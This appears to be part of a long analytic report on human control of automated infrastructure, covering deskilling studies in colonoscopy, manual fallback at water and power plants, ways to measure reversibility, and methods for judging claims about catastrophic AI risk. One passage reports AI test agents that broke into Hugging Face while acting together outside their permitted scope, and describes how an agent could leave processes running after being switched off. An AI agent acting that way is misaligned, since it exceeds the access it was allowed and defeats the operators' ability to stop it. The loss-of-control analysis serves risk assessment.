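Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while they look. Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and turned it on or off depending on the date of the examination, so some examinations were still done without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations without AI from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after.

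The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study was observational, so other changes at the same time may have contributed to the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that there were several reasons to doubt that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The clinics performed at least 1,382 eligible examinations after the AI arrived, counting those done with and without it, compared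 with 795 before, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. They also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and called that evidence an early signal. A trial published later, in June 2026, had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

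| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had more patients with symptoms and more time to learn behind them, so their higher final figure is not evidence that AI trained them. Some of them performed only a few examinations in that phase, which makes a modest effect easy to miss.

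Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any deskilling may fade once people stop using AI. This would ease worries about a permanent loss of control. At a waterworks, however, the first hour after a failure matters most, and an average over a hundred examinations could easily hide poor performance on the first day without AI.

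Plant operators could lose more skill than the doctors did, because a doctor using AI still guides the instrument and examines the bowel, while an operator under closed-loop control may not adjust the process by hand for months. But opening a valve to a marked position is much easier than spotting a small growth on a moving image.

### Plants that went back to manual operation

In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which serves two townships. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. Staff took it offline and ran the station by hand, and CISA said at the time that there was no known risk to the drinking water. Nathanhammer also reports that officials later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make in the United States, including at least 34 at water and wastewater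 sites.

A worse case in Ukraine in 2015 ended in much the same way. Attackers opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off power to about 230,000 customers for up to six hours. Crews restored it by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

Both cases show that manual fallback (the ability of staff to run a system safely without the automation) can work under pressure, although neither involved an AI controller. They were also fairly easy tests, because Aliquippa had only one affected station and the Ukrainian crews only had to return switches to their earlier positions. At a plant that had relied on a learned controller for ten years, staff might have to choose suitable settings for pumps that nobody had ever run without the controller.

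There is little public evidence on how often operators rehearse. American rules require gas pipeline operators to test a plan for manual operation at least once a calendar year, but they describe it as a communication plan, so a company might comply by testing only how staff would contact each other. European grid law requires a test of each black-start power station at least every three years. Yet after the Iberian blackout, Spain's regulator found that nobody had comprehensively tested the whole restart. Statistics on rehearsals at waterworks seem to be even scarcer, so it is unclear whether Aliquippa was typical.

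### How a way back can close

Remote connections can let two people run a plant that once needed six, as nathanhammer points out. This saves money but makes manual operation harder when it is needed. Suppose a water company has 40 pumping stations and 12 technicians. Running a station by hand takes one person at a time, and filling that post around the clock takes about five employees. The company could run two stations by hand indefinitely, but it would need about 200 people to run all 40. Its 12 technicians are enough if stations fail one at a time, but not if all of them run the same faulty update. Neighbouring companies could lend staff, unless they use the same software and need those staff for their own stations.

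The remaining staff may also know less about the equipment. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), plant operators assumed that a supervisor who would oversee a whole series of robot-operated workstations would lack the experience that comes from daily maintenance. Their own jobs may have influenced this view, but it agrees with Bainbridge's argument about how people learn a process.

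Experienced people also need time to pass on what they know. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, write that expert grid operators have heavy workloads and little capacity to mentor newcomers. They propose an AI assistant that would help trainees use simulation tools and suggest other approaches to them. It could preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when the experts retire, or it could become the only place where that knowledge exists. The outcome would probably depend on whether trainees sometimes have to solve problems without the assistant.

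Dependence on a supplier can also build up unnoticed. A utility may own its pumps while the software company holds the model, the years of data behind it and the only staff who can retrain it. If the supplier closes or triples its price, the utility can in principle return to its old fixed rules, but those rules may have been written for pumps it replaced five years ago. Keeping the rules up to date costs little compared with rewriting them in an emergency, but it is an obvious budget cut because the rules aren't used on a normal day.

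Some systems, such as a grid's frequency control or 10,000 home batteries, are too fast or too numerous for any number of staff to operate manually. Bainbridge thought failures that develop within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought people should not build the process.

But people can depend on automation without depending on a particular learned controller. They can take back control of the batteries by replacing the software with a simple rule, such as charging at half power at night. They would lose some efficiency, but an engineer could again read the program. This would fail only if the system had come to need something no simple program can do, for instance if the grid had used up so much spare capacity that only the optimiser could keep it within its limits.

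### Measuring reversibility

The chiller trials that Luo and colleagues described accidentally demonstrate one way to measure whether people can still take over. The learned controller alternated daily with the old rules, so the team repeatedly showed that the plant could run without it. The controller saved 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other, so going back to the old rules raised energy use by about 10% and 15%. A plant owner could repeat this test one day a month to see whether that increase was growing.

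Where people approve the software's advice, the simplest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations they reject. It is also easy to misread. If a share $b$ of the recommendations is bad, operators catch a share $c$ of those, and they never reject a good one, then

$$\text{override rate} = b\,c, \qquad \text{bad advice that gets through} = b\,(1-c)$$

Suppose 2% of the software's recommendations are bad and operators override 90% of those, so the override rate is 1.8%. A year later the rate has fallen to 0.18%. The software may have improved until only 0.2% of its recommendations are bad, with operators still catching 90% of them. In that case, 0.02% of all recommendations are bad ones that get through. Or the software may be unchanged while operators catch only 9% of its bad recommendations. Then 1.82% get through, 91 times as many, with the same override rate.

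One can tell these apart by giving operators some advice that is known to be bad. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it, so a simulator is a better place for this test than the live plant. The simulator has to model the process correctly. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* describes a model that can run 1,000 steps ahead in about 1.2 seconds on one ordinary processor, which would be convenient for practice. But in two test periods this model predicted less ammonium with less oxygen, and a trainee could wrongly take that for a general rule.

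Drills test skill and time directly, especially if they are unannounced and include the night shift. They have to be frequent to prove much. If a crew passes 10 drills out of 10, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 passes out of 30, the upper limit is about 10%. A company with many similar plants could pool its results, as long as the crews have similar training.

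Another useful measure is how long a plant can run safely without the software, compared with how long the software would take to repair or replace. If tired staff can keep a treatment works going for 72 hours and the supplier can restore the controller in 24, the works has a margin of two days. If the fault is in the model and a replacement takes two weeks, the works has no adequate fallback, even though it would pass a one-day drill.

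Researchers have begun to measure how people work with AI in control rooms. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has defined 12 test scenarios and 62 indicators, according to the EU's research database, CORDIS. The indicators include measures of trust and workload. Bainbridge argues that high trust and a low workload, though pleasant for operators, can accompany a loss of skill. For human control, the most important measure is how well the same people perform with the software switched off.

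### AI agents in the control room

General-purpose agents could change Bainbridge's problem because they can attempt some of the tasks that designers could not automate. Until now, unusual events have given operators occasional practice. If an agent also diagnoses faults, writes the recovery plan and carries it out, operators will have to handle only the failures that the agent cannot resolve. These would be rarer and harder, and operators would have had less practice.

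*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a proof of concept for reducing water losses in Jordan. When an AI agent detects an anomaly, it looks up the utility's policies and can then close valves, change pump speeds or isolate part of the network. It logs its reasoning in plain language. Critical actions need an operator's approval, and the software does not automatically carry out low-confidence decisions. The plan starts with alerts, then moves to advice that operators approve, and finally to autonomous control under human oversight.

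The plain-language log could help operators understand more than a learned pump controller would, but only if somebody reads it, and agents can produce a great deal of text. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) describes several ways of using language models at a treatment plant. The most intensive calls a model 360 times a day, so an operator who checked every answer would have a new one every four minutes, day and night. An operator might keep up with a less intensive version, in which the models can give recommendations at most once an hour and conventional controllers still set the equipment.

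Agents might also interfere with people's authority to stop them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had acted together outside their permitted scope. The agents were in a cyber evaluation and had hacking skills and tools that an ordinary pump controller lacks, so the incident is weak evidence about plant controllers.

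The incident is more relevant to a utility that gives a general-purpose agent passwords, network access and permission to write programs. Switching off one controller might not be enough, because the agent could have started other processes or changed settings elsewhere. The utility would need to practise withdrawing all of the agent's access at once, then check each site for anything still carrying out its instructions.

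## How to tell a supported claim from a speculative one

A utility can test whether it is able to withdraw an AI agent's access by trying to do so, but a single test cannot show that automation will end people's control of their water or electricity permanently. People therefore assess such claims in parts, using methods that engineers, ecologists and forecasters developed for other problems. Each method can support only some kinds of claim.

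### Fault trees and STPA

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. The engineer joins causes with OR where any one of them would be enough, and with AND where they all have to happen. Suppose a town loses its water if the pump stops and the backup supply also fails. If the pump's controller has a 10% chance of failing in a year and its power supply has a 5% chance, the chance that the pump stops is

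$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.95) = 14.5\%$$

If the backup fails on one in five of those occasions, the town runs out of water about once in 34 years. The tree also helps decide where to spend money, because halving the controller's failure rate would extend that interval to about 51 years, compared with 69 for halving the backup's.

These figures depend on known failure rates, and last year's rate may not apply to a controller that retrains every night. The tree also contains only failures somebody thought of. It is poorly suited to analysing harm that occurs when nothing has failed, such as a river shrinking because the irrigation upstream works as intended.

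System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, covers such cases. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including managers and regulators as well as software. For each command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it when needed, gives it when it would cause harm, gives it at the wrong moment, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out what could lead to each of these, such as a late sensor reading.

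For example, the rooftop solar panels that made Spain's restart harder reconnected as designed, and no part had broken. A fault tree of broken parts would probably omit this problem, but an analyst using STPA would have to consider when reconnecting does harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests STPA for risks that arise through feedback and cascades, and traditional techniques for risks with a simple path from cause to effect.

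System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) produces a list of dangerous situations and rules for preventing them, but it doesn't estimate how probable they are. It can support the claim that a particular design allows an accident, but not that the accident is likely.

### Simulations and stress tests

Some problems appear only when several controllers run together. Suppose a number of pumping stations feed one water main. At the same moment each minute, each station measures the pressure and changes its output by enough to correct 60% of the error. With $n$ stations, an error of $e_t$ becomes

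$$e_{t+1} = (1 - 0.6n)\,e_t$$

One station reduces the error to 40% of its size each minute. Two stations overshoot a little but settle faster. Three overshoot by 80% of the error, so the pressure swings for a while before settling. With four, a pressure 1 bar too low becomes 1.4 bar too high, then about 2 bar too low, and the swings keep growing. Every station works correctly when an engineer tests it alone, and a company that added them one at a time might see nothing alarming until the fourth.

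A simulation like this shows that an interaction can happen under certain assumptions. In a real main, the stations might not act at the same moment, and limits on how fast each may change its output might stop the swings from growing. A simulation is good evidence about real equipment only if it correctly predicts events its builders did not use to set it up. Grid planners' studies failed that test when they did not predict the loss of data-centre load in Virginia. The simulations of whole societies that Kasirzadeh proposes would be much harder to check. Somebody would have to write an equation for how distrust slows repairs, and the results could depend mostly on that guess.

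A stress test applies a severe shock, chosen in advance, to a model or to real equipment. The N−1 rule is a stress test that grid operators run every few minutes. The result is usually a clear pass or fail, but only for the shocks on the list. A plant with 20 possible faults has 190 pairs of faults and 1,140 groups of three, and few owners would test them all. By its operator's account, the Spanish grid met every security criterion in force on the day it collapsed. A pass also doesn't show how likely the shock is, so a claim about risk needs other evidence as well.

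### Slower recovery from small shocks

Ecologists have a method that tracks the loss of resilience more directly. A system that is close to a threshold tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Let $x_t$ be how far a lake's oxygen level is from normal on day $t$, and let $a$ be the share of that gap that remains a day later. If the weather adds a random disturbance $\varepsilon_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$ each day, then

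$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - a^2}$$

| Share of the gap left after a day, $a$ | Time to recover halfway | Variance of the oxygen level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day | $1.3\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.9 | about a week | $5.3\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.99 | about ten weeks | $50\,\sigma^2$ |

At $a = 1$ the lake no longer returns to normal. A rise in $a$ over several years is therefore a reason to suspect a threshold is near, although it doesn't show exactly where it is. The lake may also be recovering more slowly for some other reason, and estimating $a$ with any precision takes a long record.

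Checking for slower recovery from disturbances works well for claims about fragile ecosystems, but it has serious gaps for engineered systems. Some thresholds give no warning. German solar panels did not respond to rising grid frequency until it reached 50.2 hertz, when they disconnected, so a grid that was recovering normally from small disturbances could still have lost 9 GW at that point. Good automation can also hide slowing recovery. A controller might restore the pressure in a water main within minutes of every disturbance, but have to run its pumps closer to full speed each year to do it. The pressure record would look healthy, and the shrinking margin would appear only in the record of pump speeds.

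### Gartner's forecast of a shutdown by 2028

Where there are no past events to count, people often turn to expert forecasts. In February 2026 the advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its example is a power grid whose predictive model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner analyst Wam Voster thinks the next great failure may come from a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update or a misplaced decimal rather than from hackers or a natural disaster. Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, a full digital copy of the system for testing changes, and monitoring with a way to reverse changes.

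The mechanism is plausible, since badly chosen fixed settings have already disconnected power plants and data centres. But Gartner's announcement gives no probability or method. It also says that modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time, which doesn't match the slow adoption that ERCOT described in 2025. Gartner sells advice to the security officers it is warning, so it has a financial interest in their concern.

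The forecast could come true even if the danger in any one country is small. The G20 has 19 member countries. If each had a 2% chance of such a shutdown every year, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one within three years would be 68%. If the yearly chance in each country were 0.2%, the probability would be 11%. To choose between these estimates, we would need to know how many AI systems can disconnect customers and how often they go wrong, and Gartner's announcement contains neither figure.

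Gartner's prediction would also be hard to judge afterwards. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. An hour of unnecessary power cuts in one region might or might not count as shutting down national infrastructure. If a misconfigured model was one of six causes of a blackout, people could disagree about whether the model was responsible.

Forecasters can avoid much of this by defining the event precisely and giving a probability. One common score, where lower is better, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 90% to an event that never happened would score 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% would score 0.36. Over many forecasts, these scores show whose judgement deserves trust. Nobody can build such a record on permanent loss of control, because a loss can't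 be shown to be permanent by any date.

### Two analyses of how AI could cause a catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* tries to make six risks concrete, including sudden and gradual loss of control. It breaks each into a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart of the steps between them. It also describes each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI system or many are involved. The paper classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many systems, and developing through feedback rather than a linear sequence of causes.

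These flowcharts help people decide where to intervene. Capable AI is mostly desirable, so according to the paper, much of the work against gradual loss of control will probably come later, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs. The paper's precedent is the stock-market crash of May 2010, when American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour, after one large sell order set off selling by automated traders. Traders had taken years to automate, so the crash is a good precedent for a slow build-up that ends in a sudden failure. But it is a poor one for loss of control, because the market recovered at once and, as the paper acknowledges, nobody lost autonomy.

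The dimensions involve a lot of judgement. For instance, the discussion of gradual loss of control lists the AI's competence as variable, but the summary table lists the AI as competent. The paper also classifies the harm as falling mainly on those directly involved, which would be wrong for a town whose river shrinks because of software used on farms upstream. It acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, that each flowchart covers only one scenario, and that it assigns no probabilities.

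*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, is stricter about what counts as evidence. It is a failure-mode analysis, which traces how something could go wrong and what could stop it, and its conclusions are cautious. It requires separate arguments for what starts the harm, how the harm spreads, why the safeguards fail and why people cannot recover. It also separates observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations, and both from existential outcomes. For environmental systems, data centres disconnecting together from Virginia's grid is an observed mechanism. A million batteries failing together because they run the same learned model would be an extrapolation. A permanent loss of human control over the grid would be an existential outcome only if it also permanently curtailed humanity's future.

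The paper counts a loss of human influence as permanent only if people never again have a realistic way to restore it. If a country failed for 50 years to regain influence over its automated institutions, that would show only that recovery was slow or difficult. Anyone claiming the loss was permanent would still have to explain what had made recovery impossible by any realistic means.

Such a loss could happen without a disaster, so the paper counts two kinds of route. If $C$ is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, $E$ is any permanent existential outcome and $Q$ is the chance of avoiding $E$ after a catastrophe, then

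$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

The paper gives no numbers, but an example with invented ones shows why both terms matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 5% chance that it leads to permanent loss, and a 2% chance of permanent loss without any catastrophe. The total risk of permanent loss is 0.5% plus 2%, or 2.5%, so anyone who studied only catastrophes would miss four fifths of it.

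The paper also warns against judging safety by $Q$ alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 1% chance of a permanent one, and better safeguards cut these to 1% and 0.8%. The risk of a permanent catastrophe has fallen, but the share of catastrophes that are permanent has risen from 9% to 44%, because the safeguards mostly prevented recoverable ones.

### The arithmetic of a six-link chain

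One sequence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires six things to fail: the AI's alignment with its designers' intentions, the evaluation of its abilities, the limits on its access, governance, attempts to intervene, and finally recovery. If $p_i$ is the probability of failure number $i$ given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole chain is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

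If every $p_i$ is 0.9, the whole story has a probability of about 53%, so a story can be barely more likely than not even when each step is very likely. If every $p_i$ is 0.5, the probability is about 1.6%. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering each $p_i$ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the probability to about 26%, and few people could justify choosing one of those values over the other.

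The most common mistake is to estimate each link separately and multiply the answers as if the links were independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country has a weak regulator. With a weak regulator each of the six safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and otherwise each has a 40% chance. Someone who looked at the safeguards one at a time would correctly find that each fails with a probability of 50%, and would conclude that all six fail with a probability of 1.6%. The true figure is

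$$0.2 \times 0.9^6 + 0.8 \times 0.4^6 \approx 11\%$$

which is seven times as high. Once five safeguards have failed, the regulator is almost certainly weak, so the chance that the last one fails is 87%, not 50%. Multiplying would give the right answer if the assessor had used conditional probabilities like this one throughout. The paper makes the same point without numbers when it warns that safeguards may rely on the same infrastructure, institutions or information.

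Another mistake is to treat one chain as the whole risk. If ten independent chains could lead to the same outcome, each with a 1.6% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 15%. Someone who shows that one chain is unlikely has therefore shown very little about the total risk.

The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Six steps with a probability of 0.9 each give an overall probability of 53%. Without any new evidence, a sceptic can lower that to 28% by splitting them into twelve steps at 0.9 each, and a pessimist can raise it to 81% by merging them into two. Splitting a step makes sense only if each smaller step gets a correspondingly higher probability, and people who split a story finely may forget to adjust.

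### A machine told to de-acidify the oceans

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a hypothetical environmental example to show how a machine could cause a catastrophe by doing what it was told. Governments ask a very capable AI to reverse ocean acidification. They know that badly stated objectives are dangerous, so they require that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The AI finds a fast catalyst, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. The journalist Sarah Wells reported that Russell made a similar point on BBC radio about an AI told to solve climate change.

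The difficulty of listing every unacceptable situation in advance has solid support, since the managers in the cooling trials also struggled to do it. The rest of the example is much more speculative, because nobody knows of such a catalyst. Burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about a thousandth of the atmosphere's oxygen, so the reaction would need a far larger supply of material to combine with the oxygen. The thought experiment can still illustrate its point about objectives if the chemistry is wrong, but it is not evidence that this particular disaster could happen.

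Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) sets Russell's general argument against an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker thinks such stories require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to transform the world but too stupid to understand what people wanted. The point about stupidity is weaker, because a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue the objective it had. The point about testing is stronger, because governments would presumably try a catalyst in a tank, and measure the air above the tank, before releasing it into the sea. But competition or panic could lead them to skip the trial, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because a company had left out precautions it knew how to take.

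Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine should ask before using up the oxygen. The example applies to general-purpose agents that can invent and carry out new plans. A chiller controller that chooses among twelve setpoints cannot discover a catalyst, however bad its objective.

### Five tests for a claim about accumulating harm

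Five questions help to show how much support a claim has:

1. **Has anyone observed each link?** An observation on the same kind of equipment is the best evidence, followed by one on similar equipment, then a simulation. Evidence for one link does not carry over to the next. A thousand well-documented voltage dips would not show that operators had lost the ability to restart a grid.

2. **Is there a measurable quantity that accumulates?** If harm is building up, something ought to be rising or falling. It could be the water that a river basin consumes, the number of megawatts that one supplier can update at once, or the share of staff who have never run the plant by hand. "Human influence" is hard to use in this way until somebody decides how to measure it.

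3. **Would the harm occur without AI?** This takes a comparison. Suppose farms that adopt learned irrigation control raise their water consumption from 60 to 72 units per hectare, while similar farms without it go from 60 to 68. The software is responsible for about 4 of the extra 12 units, and something else, perhaps a hotter climate, for the other 8. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that cyberattacks, economic shocks and infrastructure failures all happen without advanced AI, so the useful question is how AI changes their likelihood, size or speed.

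4. **What prevents recovery?** A claim of permanent loss has to name the obstacle and explain why people could not remove it, even slowly and at great expense. Extinct species and compacted aquifers are obstacles of this kind. A shortage of trained staff usually is not.

5. **What finding would count against the claim?** Suppose someone argues that rising faults show automation is dangerous, and also that falling faults show people are becoming dangerously dependent. No fault record could then count against the argument. A better version would predict that crews do worse in unannounced drills each year as automation spreads. Five years of steady results would then be evidence that the prediction was wrong.

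The paper offers quantities that researchers could measure for these tests, including the chance of noticing a specified fault in time to respond and the chance that the response works. A water company could estimate both from drills. The figures would apply to that company's plants and faults, and extending them to a whole country would need further assumptions.

### The tests applied to five claims

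The table applies the tests to the New York thermostats, the irrigation paradox, Gartner's forecast, Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario and Russell's ocean example. A bolder wording of any of these claims would need more evidence.

| Claim | Has anyone observed each link? | Is there a measurable quantity that accumulates? | Would the harm occur without AI? | What prevents recovery? | What would count against it? |
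|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared thermostat schedules will raise winter peaks as homes switch to electric heating | Mostly. The schedules are on record, but the future peak is an estimate. | Yes: the number of electrically heated homes on the same schedule | Yes, ordinary timers can do it | Very little. Suppliers can change the default or add a random delay. | Peaks that do not grow as more homes on these schedules install heat pumps |
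| More efficient irrigation often leaves less water for others | Yes for sprinklers and drip lines, no for learned controllers | Yes: water consumed across the basin | Yes | Farms come to depend on the water, and some wetlands and aquifers may not recover | Basin-wide accounts showing that consumption usually stays level without a cap |
| Misconfigured AI will shut down national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 (Gartner) | Only in part. Bad settings have caused large disconnections, but the known cases did not depend on AI. | Gartner names none. One could count AI systems able to disconnect customers. | Similar shutdowns do | Nothing in the forecast, which concerns a shutdown and not a permanent loss | The deadline passing without such a shutdown |
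| AI-related disruptions weaken society until an attack on power grids causes an unrecoverable collapse (MISTER) | Some links separately, such as attacks on grids, but never the whole chain | Not yet. Resilience on this scale has no agreed measure. | Partly. People can attack grids and spread disinformation without AI. | War and distrust, though the scenario does not establish that they would last forever | Repair that keeps pace with damage for decades, if someone first defined how to measure both |
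| A capable AI with a badly stated environmental objective kills everyone (Russell) | Incomplete objectives, yes. The catalyst and a machine able to find and release it, no. | None, because the harm is sudden | People could make the same mistake, but probably not with the same speed or ability | Everyone is dead | Very capable machines that reliably check with people before taking irreversible steps |

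The thermostat and irrigation claims are well supported, partly because they are modest. Neither involves a loss of human control or requires AI. Citing the thermostat study as evidence that people will lose control of the grid would be making a different claim, which would have to be tested separately and would fail at least the fourth test.

Gartner's claim has the clearest deadline but little published evidence. Kasirzadeh explains her reasoning for MISTER at length but sets no threshold or date that could prove her wrong. Russell's example describes a single sudden error, so the question about accumulation hardly applies to it. Its poor result on that question is not a fault, and the example is no evidence for or against the idea that small optimisations add up.

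### Why an unsupported claim may still be true

A claim that fails a test lacks support, but the failure isn't a reason to reject it. Before July 2024, a claim that dozens of Virginia's data centres would disconnect from the grid within seconds of each other would have failed the first test, because nobody had seen a loss of that size there. It would still have been true, because their equipment was already programmed with the rules that made them disconnect.

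A lack of evidence counts more strongly against a claim when people have searched thoroughly for that evidence. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a thorough search would find evidence nine times in ten if it were true and never if it were false. If that search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If a more limited search would find evidence only one time in ten when the claim is true, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 18%.

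Much of the search for problems in environmental systems has been limited. Several owners of Spanish power plants had no fault records, few water companies publish the results of drills in manual operation, and hardly anyone measures water consumption across a basin before and after farms adopt new software. The absence of reported deskilling at waterworks is therefore weak evidence that staff have kept their skills. It would be much stronger evidence if a hundred companies had run unannounced drills for ten years and published any failures.

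The last two tests need more care, because some true claims will always do badly on them. If people were about to lose control permanently, nobody could show in advance that they would never regain it. A sudden disaster of the kind Russell describes would have no smaller ones before it to study. Precautions against such dangers are reasonable when the harm would be enormous and the precaution is cheap, such as an independent trip on a pump. An expensive precaution, such as giving up the forecasts that let a grid run with less standby plant, needs better evidence that the danger is real and that the precaution would reduce it.
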